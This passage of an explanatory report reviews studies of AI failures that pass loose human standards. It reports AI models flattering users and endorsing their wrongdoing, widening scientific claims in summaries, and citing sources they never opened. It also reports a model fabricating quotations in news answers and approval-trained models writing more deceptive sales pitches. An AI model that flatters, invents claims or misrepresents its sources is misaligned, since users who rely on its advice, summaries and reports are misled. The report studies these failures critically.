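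### Newer models and the apps people use

OpenAI said it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025. Ye and colleagues objected in May 2026 that the model was still substantially sycophantic on the ELEPHANT benchmark. Both can be right, because the benchmark scores show improvement on some behaviours but not others.

GPT-5 hedged far less than GPT-4o. On general advice, it was indirect 32 points more often than people were, compared with 78 points for GPT-4o. It cleared both parties of wrongdoing in 22% of pairs, compared with 40% for GPT-4o. But it accepted users' framing more often than GPT-4o on three of the four sets of prompts, and it left about 95% of the doubtful assumptions unchallenged, more than any other model in the test. So GPT-5 gushed and hedged less, which a user might notice, but accepted users' framing more, which is easy to miss. A comparison of two models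 can't show that OpenAI's changes caused this, but a developer who looked only for obvious flattery would have overestimated the progress.

Klem and Peters repeated much of the test in 2026 on four newer models, though not the companies' most powerful ones. They also examined a problem with earlier research, nearly all of which reached models through the *API*, the connection that software developers use. Most people use an app or website instead, where the company may add its own instructions to the model. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts both ways and collected 57,000 responses. The table gives the share of results they classed as sycophantic, with all four behaviours combined:

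| Model | Through the API | In the consumer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

These rates have no human baseline subtracted, so they don't show whether models have improved since the original test. But they suggest that API tests understate how much flattery most users of the three American chatbots get. The difference was especially large for ChatGPT's moral sycophancy, which was 24 points higher in the consumer interface. DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the API, where it cleared both parties in 82.3% of pairs, compared with 43.0% on its website.

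Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their consumer chatbots to be warm and supportive, but their experiment couldn't identify the cause. They also started a new conversation for every prompt, so their tests left out anything a chatbot picks up about a regular user. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (MIT EECS, 2026), a notice of MIT research, warns that the context of long-term conversations can lead a model to mirror the user's views. If so, people who use one chatbot for years may get more agreement than any of these tests recorded.

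Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce sycophancy when they target it directly. Anthropic used training data on personal guidance for Opus 4.7, and reports that the model's sycophancy rate in conversations about relationships was half that of Opus 4.6 and that it also improved on other subjects.

### What agreement does to the person asking

Flattering advice would matter less if people discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether they do. The paper is best known for a different result, which some press reports give as 49% and others as 49 percentage points.

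The abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 points higher, or about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would give an average of only about 58%, which is too low because even the least sycophantic model was 38 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

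On Reddit posts where the forum had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the author 51% of the time and people 0%. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the 49 figure for general advice and the Reddit posts combined, which fits, since 49 is about midway between the 48 for general advice and the 51 for Reddit. On general advice alone, then, the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did.

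Both comparisons probably exaggerate the difference between models and people. People scored 0% on the Reddit posts because the researchers had selected posts that the forum condemned, so a new group of readers would probably have cleared some of the posters too. On general advice, the researchers counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, a median of 885 per model out of 3,027. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) counted the remaining replies in other ways and report that models still endorsed users much more often than people did.

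The researchers tested how such replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit, in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o hadn't. Each read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

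Participants who got the flattering replies rated themselves 43% and 62% more in the right in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, and 25% more in the one about their own conflicts. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends was 21% and 28% lower in the imagined conflicts and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. These judgements did not differ significantly according to whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it.

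The live experiment is the most realistic, but it compared a flattering chatbot with a condemning one, not with a fair adviser. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Flattery could have made people less willing to make amends, condemnation could have made them more willing, or both. Nobody had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts, so some who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people often read neutral replies as approval. That makes practical sense, but it leaves the harm from flattery alone uncertain.

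The finding that users prefer flattery calls for the same caution. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and in two of the experiments were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. But each participant saw only one kind of reply, and the alternative was a chatbot that told them they were wrong. People evidently like flattery better than that, but they might still choose an adviser who took their side only when they deserved it.

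Stanford reports that participants described both chatbots as objective at about the same rate. This is more worrying for advice held to loose standards, because someone who accepts advice for sounding impartial would have accepted it from either chatbot.

The preference also appears in developers' training data, though it is small there. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined pairs of replies to requests for advice, in which people or AI judges had marked one reply as better. Validation appeared in 38% of the preferred replies and 33% of the rejected ones. Shapira and colleagues' work on RLHF suggests that training can turn a mild preference like this into a much larger change in behaviour.

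Severe effects on users appear to be rare. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. This is broader than sycophancy, since a chatbot can also take over someone's decisions by giving orders. They found severe potential for such harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, though rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's summary puts the rate at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, depending on the subject.

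According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the affected users at first rated these conversations positively. A developer who looked for harmful advice among the worst-rated conversations would probably miss many of these.

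## What do summaries and rewrites change without the reader noticing?

A summary can contain errors that readers would catch by checking the source, but people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the source. Authors who ask a model to polish a draft have the original, but they would have to compare the two versions line by line to see what changed.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, quote a medical paper on the drug dulaglutide. Over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. A summary of this paper could go wrong in at least four ways:

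| Flaw | What the summary might do | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Say that patients also lost weight | Look for the claim in the paper |
| Omission | Leave out the result on body mass index | Read the whole paper, since the summary gives no hint that anything is missing |
| Widened claim | Call the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes | Compare the claim with the doses, period and patients in the trial |
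| Shift of emphasis | Open with body mass index and mention blood sugar last | Work out which result the paper treats as the main one |

The example of a widened claim is real and comes from Meta's Llama 3.3, while the other three examples are made up. A search for a name or number will expose many invented claims, but finding the other flaws takes a fairly careful reading of the source.

### Widened claims in summaries of science

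Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of research abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many cases the claim covered ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A summary overgeneralised if it contained such a conclusion and the original did not.

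Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. Most models' summaries contained them far more often, and telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies usually made this worse:

| Model | Generalised conclusions, simple request | When told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

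The researchers also compared three models' summaries with ones experts had written of the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries contained broad generalisations about as often as the original articles did. The researchers describe the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain them, but this is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad generalisation, the same ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many.

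The definition is also strict. It counts a change from saying that coffee "did not result in" extra heartbeats to saying it "does not" increase them, which many readers would consider harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether the broader conclusions were justified or test whether readers noticed the change. Their findings are good evidence that models drop the limits scientists put on their results, but weaker evidence about how often this misleads anyone.

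They suspect that RLHF is partly responsible, because raters may prefer confident, broadly applicable answers. But *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that people clearly disliked sweeping statements in science reporting when asked directly, while ChatGPT-5 preferred them. Models also rated such claims more highly than laypeople or scientists did, so the models may simply overestimate how credible the claims are. Still, raters who say they dislike sweeping statements might pick one anyway when comparing two fluent answers without seeing the source.

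### Have newer models stopped doing this?

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested newer systems on a harder task, writing long reports from many sources. The researchers looked for *smoothing*, where a conclusion has some support but is stronger or broader than the cited documents warrant. One AI agent searched those documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it, and an AI judge scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

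For every system, at least 22% of the main conclusions scored 3 or more, which the researchers treat as materially misleading. On the largest set of questions, the rate was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, just over half for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models were the most faithful in Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so a good record on short summaries may not carry over to long reports.

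One report described three techniques for making models cheaper to run, each of which had worked in some settings. It concluded that using them together "ensures" that very large models stay fast, but none of the evidence covered the combination. A reader who checks the citations one by one can miss this flaw.

The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the AI judge. Two people scored 73 of the claims, and one of them agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If that level of agreement held for all the claims the judge scored 3 or more, the confirmed rate for Opus 5.5 would be closer to a third than a half, not counting any cases the judge missed. The researchers didn't score reports written by people, so the study can't show whether people do better.

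Part of the problem is that the agents cite documents they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%, relying on search results for the rest. When the researchers supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the rate of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered the rate nearly as much.

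Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to widen claims more than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception. But they ran their last tests in March 2025, and Singha Roy and colleagues measured something different, so the two studies can't show whether the rate has fallen since. Invented claims seem to be less of a problem, but a summary that has none and reads well can still claim too much. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' summaries contain fewer inventions than human-written reference summaries, and that people often prefer the models' versions. It disputes the conclusion some researchers draw from this, that models have largely solved summarisation.

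### What journalists found in answers about the news

A chatbot's answer about the news is also a kind of summary, usually of articles the user hasn't read. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a study in which 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked such answers. Each broadcaster put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and whether they separated opinion from fact. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer, according to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part.

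The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as links that don't support the claim, were the most common, at 31%. Gemini had them in 72% of its answers, which raised the overall figure a great deal. Significant inaccuracies matter more to someone who reads only the answer. They appeared in 20% of answers, with little difference between the four assistants.

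Some of the inaccuracies were in direct quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave three quotes that didn't match its sources. Two appeared to be made up. In the third, Perplexity changed the union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Both phrases sound like something a union leader would say, so a reader would have to open the cited article to notice the change.

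Professional journalists found these errors by checking the answers, often about subjects their own newsrooms had covered. The broadcasters have a stake in the results, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. The EBU didn't test whether ordinary readers could spot the errors, for instance by planting known ones. But it cites a separate BBC survey in which just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

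The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier, and its own answers show some improvement since then. The share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, even though the first round had used paid versions of several assistants. The share with significant inaccuracies fell only from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

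Later audits measured different things, so they don't update these rates. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reports that chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement. A user who checked only the facts would miss those failures.

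### How losses build up over repeated edits

Someone who revises a document with a model may ask for dozens of changes, and each one starts from whatever the last one left. If every edit preserves 99% of the content, the share left after 20 edits is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. In a 3,000-word report, no single edit would lose more than 30 words, but together they would lose about 550. An author who compared each version only with the previous one would never see a large change. This is quality drift within a single document.

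Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured the losses by having models make edits and then undo them. For example, a model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. The researchers chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and ran these tests on 52 kinds of document, from recipes to crystallography files.

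The researchers wrote software that scores each kind of document against its original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing it as 0.2 kg has no effect. No human readers took part, but the researchers tried GPT-5.4 as a judge and found that it often missed such differences.

After 20 edits, the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. But 17 models preserved Python code almost perfectly. The losses were greater in longer documents. In a separate test, nine image models preserved no more than about 30% after 20 edits.

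The losses were less steady than the 99% example suggests. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, in which a document lost at least ten points in one pair of edits. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. Its losses also slowed. It preserved 94.3% after the first two edits and 71.5% by the end, compared with the roughly 56% it would have preserved had the initial rate of loss continued.

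This should help authors a little, because one large failure is easier to catch than many tiny ones. But weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly kept it and introduced errors. An author may notice a missing section more easily than a wrong figure in a table that looks complete. Better models may therefore make fewer errors but leave a larger share of them hidden, although nobody has tested this on readers.

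Models are clearly improving overall. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the test, preserved only 14.7%, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, preserved 71.5%. At that pace, later models probably lose less than 25%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* adds that the benchmark is a stress test with little human checking between edits, and that commercial products can reduce the losses with their own checks. The 25% is best read as a warning about letting a model edit unsupervised, not as an estimate of the damage to a typical user's document.

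### When a rewrite changes the argument

An edit can also keep every topic in a text but change the author's argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their own drafts after expert feedback, and the researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

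One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason and removed the "perhaps". The new sentence doesn't make sense as an argument, but it reads smoothly enough that a tired author could easily approve it.

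To measure such changes across all the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues represented the meaning of each draft as a set of numbers. The models' revisions changed these numbers more than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction across essays. This held even when the researchers asked for minimal changes. But style can also affect the numbers, and the reversed conclusions come from selected examples, so the study doesn't show how often a grammar check changes an author's position.

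The same paper is one of the few to report what people think of the AI text they accept. In its experiment, 100 participants wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini. An AI judge classified each essay's position. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among participants who had the model write much of their text than among those who had no model. These heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the group without the model was with theirs.

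That comparison is weaker than a randomised trial suggests. The researchers chose at random who could use the model, but participants decided how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been happier to let it write. The satisfaction result is still a bad sign for loose standards, because these authors did notice that something had changed and accepted the essay anyway. (Whether a writing assistant can change what its user believes is a separate question.)

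Software could make the changes easier to see. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, found that models tend to scatter edits through a text and notably change its meaning, while people make self-contained edits that preserve it. They trained a model to suggest changes one sentence at a time, so that an author can accept or reject each one. An author is much more likely to notice that a model has swapped "perks" and "cons" in a single marked sentence than in a clean new draft.

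## What gets through when copy, fiction and images are judged by taste?

Unlike a summary or a rewrite, a slogan, a story or a painting for a video game usually has no original to check it against, so the person who commissioned it judges it mostly by taste. Someone judging by taste lets false claims through, and also can't tell that thousands of other people have received nearly the same slogan.

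### Advertising copy trained to please buyers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how sales copy changes when a model learns from its audience's reactions. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing pitches for 1,024 electronics products from Amazon. GPT-4o-mini played 20 customers with different personalities, who read two pitches, commented on them and picked one. The simpler training method taught the model to imitate the pitches that most customers picked. The other, called *text feedback*, also taught it to predict the customers' comments.

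The researchers then tested the models on 1,024 new products. The simulated customers chose between pitches from the trained and untrained models, and GPT-4o checked the pitches against the product descriptions.

The paper's abstract says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Nobody bought anything, though. The 6.3 is how far the trained Llama's share of the customers' choices exceeded 50%, in percentage points, and the two figures come from different training methods:

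| Model and training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

If each model wrote one pitch per product, the 14% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches to 27. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, but that doesn't show whether another thousand products would give the same result. Qwen's results also fit poorly with the idea that false claims win customers over, because its misleading pitches increased by more than Llama's while the customers barely preferred them.

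The evidence is stronger with the paper's other two tasks, election messages and social media posts. With them included, harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with text feedback. So training on approval often made these models less accurate, though the change in advertising was small.

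One of the paper's examples shows how approval can rise while accuracy falls. An untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After training with text feedback, the pitch described a "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description doesn't mention silicone. The customers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win them over as easily as a true one. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but nothing in the training penalised them for making things up.

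Like the simulated customers, real people preferred the pitch from the Llama model trained with text feedback, picking it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Both groups had to choose one of the two pitches, and neither handled the products. They also couldn't return a case that turned out to be hard plastic, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, so the experiment can't show how much these consequences would discourage a real seller from using misleading copy.

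Before publication, someone at the agency or the client could catch the silicone claim by asking where it came from, but there is little evidence on whether they do. In *When AI speeds up advertising, ethical thinking can slow down*, Lim, Kim and Cooley describe a study of advertising and marketing practitioners. Most could readily name familiar risks, such as bias and intellectual property, but they often put off thinking about them and implicitly left responsibility to the tool, the client or senior leaders. If the agency and the client each expect the other to check, the claim goes out unchecked. Lim and colleagues' account includes no figures, so it's unclear how often this happens.

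### Expert and ordinary readers of fiction

Fiction contains few claims that could mislead a buyer, so the main thing to judge is the writing quality. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

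Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report what appears to be the same contest with 131 lay judges. Several people judged each pair of passages, and the majority decided. The table shows how often they thought the human passage was better written:

| How the AI learned the author's style | Experts preferred the human | Lay judges preferred the human |
|---|---|---|
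| Instructions and sample passages | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Further training on the author's complete works | 37.8% | 31.1% |

The first row covers only 150 pairs, so the lay judges' 44% could easily be chance variation around an even split. The larger group of general readers modestly preferred the AI's writing, choosing it in 50 to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

Lay judges tended to favour writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for them. Experts paid more attention to the narrator's perspective, the imagery and whether the passage explained too much. They also agreed with each other far more. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the first set of passages was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay judges.

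The experts therefore seem to share a standard that most general readers don't apply. A general reader who enjoys a clichéd story has still got what they wanted, but a literary publisher that relied on general readers' approval would accept prose that its critics would dislike.

For 30 of the authors, the researchers trained GPT-4o on the author's complete works, and the experts' preference reversed. Pangram, an AI detector, recognised 97% of the earlier AI passages but only 3% of the new ones. Experts had been less likely to choose the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. The new passages may have been better written, or the experts may have lost the clues that put them off. The experiment can't show which, because there is no ground truth for how good a paragraph is.

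In interviews afterwards, one of the writers admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had picked the easier passage over the more original one, so experts can apply a loose standard too. The contest also used models from 2024 and passages too short to show the flaws of a whole novel, such as a stalled plot or a character who has the same revelation in every chapter.

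*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier studies in which average readers rated AI texts above human ones, even those by canonical authors, while literary experts preferred texts by professional writers.

### Why nobody notices sameness in one output

Even an expert reader can't tell from one passage how many similar passages the model has written. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of repetition by collecting 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models. It measured how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

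Different companies' models also produced similar text. When asked for a short description of a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two shops could each be happy with their description until they saw the other's. The similarity is a flaw even by their own standards, because advertising copy is supposed to make a product stand out.

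In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time. The answers formed two visible groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, and the rest of the metaphors were fairly varied. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

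A user who receives one river metaphor has no reason to object, because although it's a bit worn, a person might have written it too. If a human writer used a river one time in 50, two such writers would both use one only 0.04% of the time. Two answers drawn at random from these models would both contain a river about 65% of the time. A teacher marking 30 of the models' answers would find a river in about 24 of them and easily notice the repetition, but each student sees only one answer.

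Schaeffer and colleagues also found that answers expressing different ideas can get high similarity scores. Among pairs of such answers to the same request, 20 to 32% scored above 0.8, partly because they shared a topic and a format. Pairs in the original paper scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so they were still more alike than answers with different ideas. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also give similar answers. The evidence that models repeat themselves is therefore good, but it doesn't show how much more they do so than people.

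Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. That helps a user who knows about the problem, but someone who has seen only one answer is unlikely to think to ask for a less common one.

Repetition can also be what a user wants. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that over a third involved some form of fiction. Some heavy users repeatedly asked for variations of the same or similar stories over long periods. The sameness isn't a defect for these users, but it would be for a magazine editor who received 200 of these stories from different people, or for readers who want something new from a bookshop. Each user can be satisfied with the stories they approve while the market as a whole gets duller for people who didn't approve them.

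### Stock scenes and missing women

Image generators have similar tendencies. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a prompt, another describe the picture, and the first draw a new picture from that description. They repeated this 100 times from each starting point. One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents during a crisis. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, and the last showed a luxurious red room with no trace of the crisis.

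The results of 700 runs fell into 12 groups of stock scenes, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". The count of 12 is approximate because the method puts every result into some group and uses a rule of thumb to set the number of groups. Other pairs of models also ended in stock scenes, and changing the describing model affected the drift far more than changing the image generator.

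An art director who remembered the brief would have noticed that the prime minister was gone. The experiment had no such person and used older open models, so its results apply more to unsupervised production than to an artist working with an image generator.

Some repeated shapes also cause practical problems. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) found that the image generator Midjourney kept giving chairs similar armrests and bases. In one design it replaced the chair's back with an open folding fan, regardless of whether the result would work as a chair. Someone judging the picture for style might love it and miss a problem that a furniture maker would quickly find.

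A skew in who appears in images is harder to notice. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four generations of the open model Stable Diffusion. Their prompts never mentioned gender, but face-analysis software classified 76.4% of the people as men. Half of the occupations were historically male and half historically female, and about 50% of the images would have shown men if they had matched American workforce figures.

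Women make up 48% of scientists in the workforce data, but the four models drew scientists as men 82 to 99% of the time. This skew isn't visible in any single picture. If a model draws men 90% of the time, about 35% of sets of ten pictures will show only men. At the workforce rate, this would happen in about one set in 700. A picture editor who laid out ten such pictures side by side would have a fair chance of noticing the skew.

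Updating the model didn't reliably help. The share of men was 77.0% in the oldest version, 81.0% in the third and 70.1% in the newest. The software can misjudge gender, but it agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 images, so such errors are unlikely to explain a skew this large. Gupta and Brown tested a newer OpenAI model on only 100 images, too few to say much about current commercial systems. (Whether training on people's aesthetic preferences can add a skew of its own is a separate question.)

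### AI placeholders that stayed in games

Game studios sometimes use AI images as temporary stand-ins, and artists may forget to replace one that looks good enough. In March 2026 players found AI paintings in *Crimson Desert* within days of its release, according to VGC's *Crimson Desert developer apologizes for 'accidental' inclusion of AI art* (2026). The studio, Pearl Abyss, apologised and promised to audit the whole game. It had shipped the paintings despite visible defects that pointed to AI, including smudged faces, distorted bodies and "horse people" (Kotaku, 2026).

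Players also spotted AI paintings in the free demo of *1666: Amsterdam*. The game's lead, Patrice Désilets, explained that the small team had used AI in early development to get dozens of variations in seconds. The team's standard then loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. Désilets said in GamesRadar+'s *With gen AI assets cut from Assassin's Creed creator's new game demo* (2026) that the team was used to seeing the images and "eventually we didn't even realize it was AI anymore."

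AI-generated text can go unnoticed too. In June 2025, after accusations spread on social media, the makers of *The Alters* admitted that a designer had used AI-generated text as a placeholder in a background graphic. They blamed an "internal oversight" for leaving it in, Kotaku reports. Another game, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, lost its Indie Game Award over AI placeholder art, according to OpenCritic's *Crimson Desert Dev Claims AI Assets Were Left In Accidentally*.

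Traditional placeholders are harder to overlook. Aftermath, a games site, cites the game designer Josh Sawyer in arguing that a placeholder "is supposed to look weird and bad". Anyone can see that a bright pink square is unfinished, but casual viewers can miss that a plausible oil painting is a placeholder. Obvious placeholders still sometimes get missed. GamesRadar+'s *Oops, Blood of Dawnwalker used a placeholder dev asset* describes a game that contained an image brightly labelled "do not use this asset", though anyone who sees that image knows at once what went wrong.

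In the first three games, people outside the studio exposed the placeholders. A popular game has many players, and some of them examine the paintings on the walls. Unlike the developers, they haven't spent years getting used to them. But placeholders only become news if somebody recognises them, so nobody knows how many better-looking ones are still in finished games.

### Do audiences reject AI work?

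These players are good evidence that people judging by taste do reject some AI work, and other audiences have been just as harsh. The makers of *Subnautica 2* took down an advertisement after a backlash over AI, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 Tar Trek ad sparks backlash over AI*. Another game had only 25% positive reviews on Steam when its developer conceded that players could fairly conclude "the effort is not there", according to GamesRadar+'s *After 25% positive Steam reviews, Soulslike dev realizes people hate AI slop*. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette pulled the horror novel *Shy Girl* over allegations that about 78% of it was AI-generated, according to *StoryScope* (2026).

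Readers can also prefer human work without being angry about AI. Participants in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) preferred human translations overall. Some complained that machine translation flattened the author's voice or mistranslated idioms, though many found some of the human translations disappointing too.

But audiences are often poor at recognising AI work. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, about the same as chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. People who use AI for writing every day did much better with non-fiction, but frequent AI users in the translation study had no such advantage.

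Audiences also blame AI for human mistakes. In July 2026 fans accused Square Enix of using AI in *Kingdom Hearts* art because Donald Duck had the wrong number of fingers. The company said a person had made the error, as Gach (2026) reports in *The Kingdom Hearts AI Art Controversy Has Be Cleared Up*. Two months later, a suspicious bathroom sign in *Marvel's Wolverine* turned out to be a bug in how the game displayed the image, according to GamingBolt's *Marvel's Wolverine Doesn't Have AI-Generated Assets*.

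Many of these complaints are about whether a machine made the work, not whether the work is flawed. A studio can end such a controversy by hiring a painter, even if the new paintings are no better. The public is unlikely to notice an invented silicone case or a shortage of female scientists in the same way, because neither looks like a machine's mistake.

Rejection hasn't kept AI novels out of the shops either. *StoryScope* reports that Pangram flagged nearly 20% of a sample of 14,000 self-published Amazon novels as largely AI-generated, up 41% in a year. Detectors make mistakes, and being on sale doesn't mean that anyone enjoyed the novels. But *StoryScope* also found that AI stories are recognisable from their narrative choices even without their surface style. Software can find those patterns by comparing thousands of stories, which a reader judging a single novel can't do.

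## How does a decline in a deployed model escape notice?

People who use a chatbot every day learn roughly how far to trust it. But the company can change the model at any time, sometimes without announcing it, and a worse version's answers may still pass a loose standard. This kind of quality drift occurs between versions of a model, rather than over repeated edits to one document.

A model can get worse because new training taught it something undesirable, or because of an engineering fault in the software that runs it. Engineering faults should be easier to find, because the model's behaviour before the fault is a kind of ground truth. But new training is supposed to change a model's answers, so a developer who notices a difference still has to decide whether it's an improvement.

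### OpenAI's flattering update

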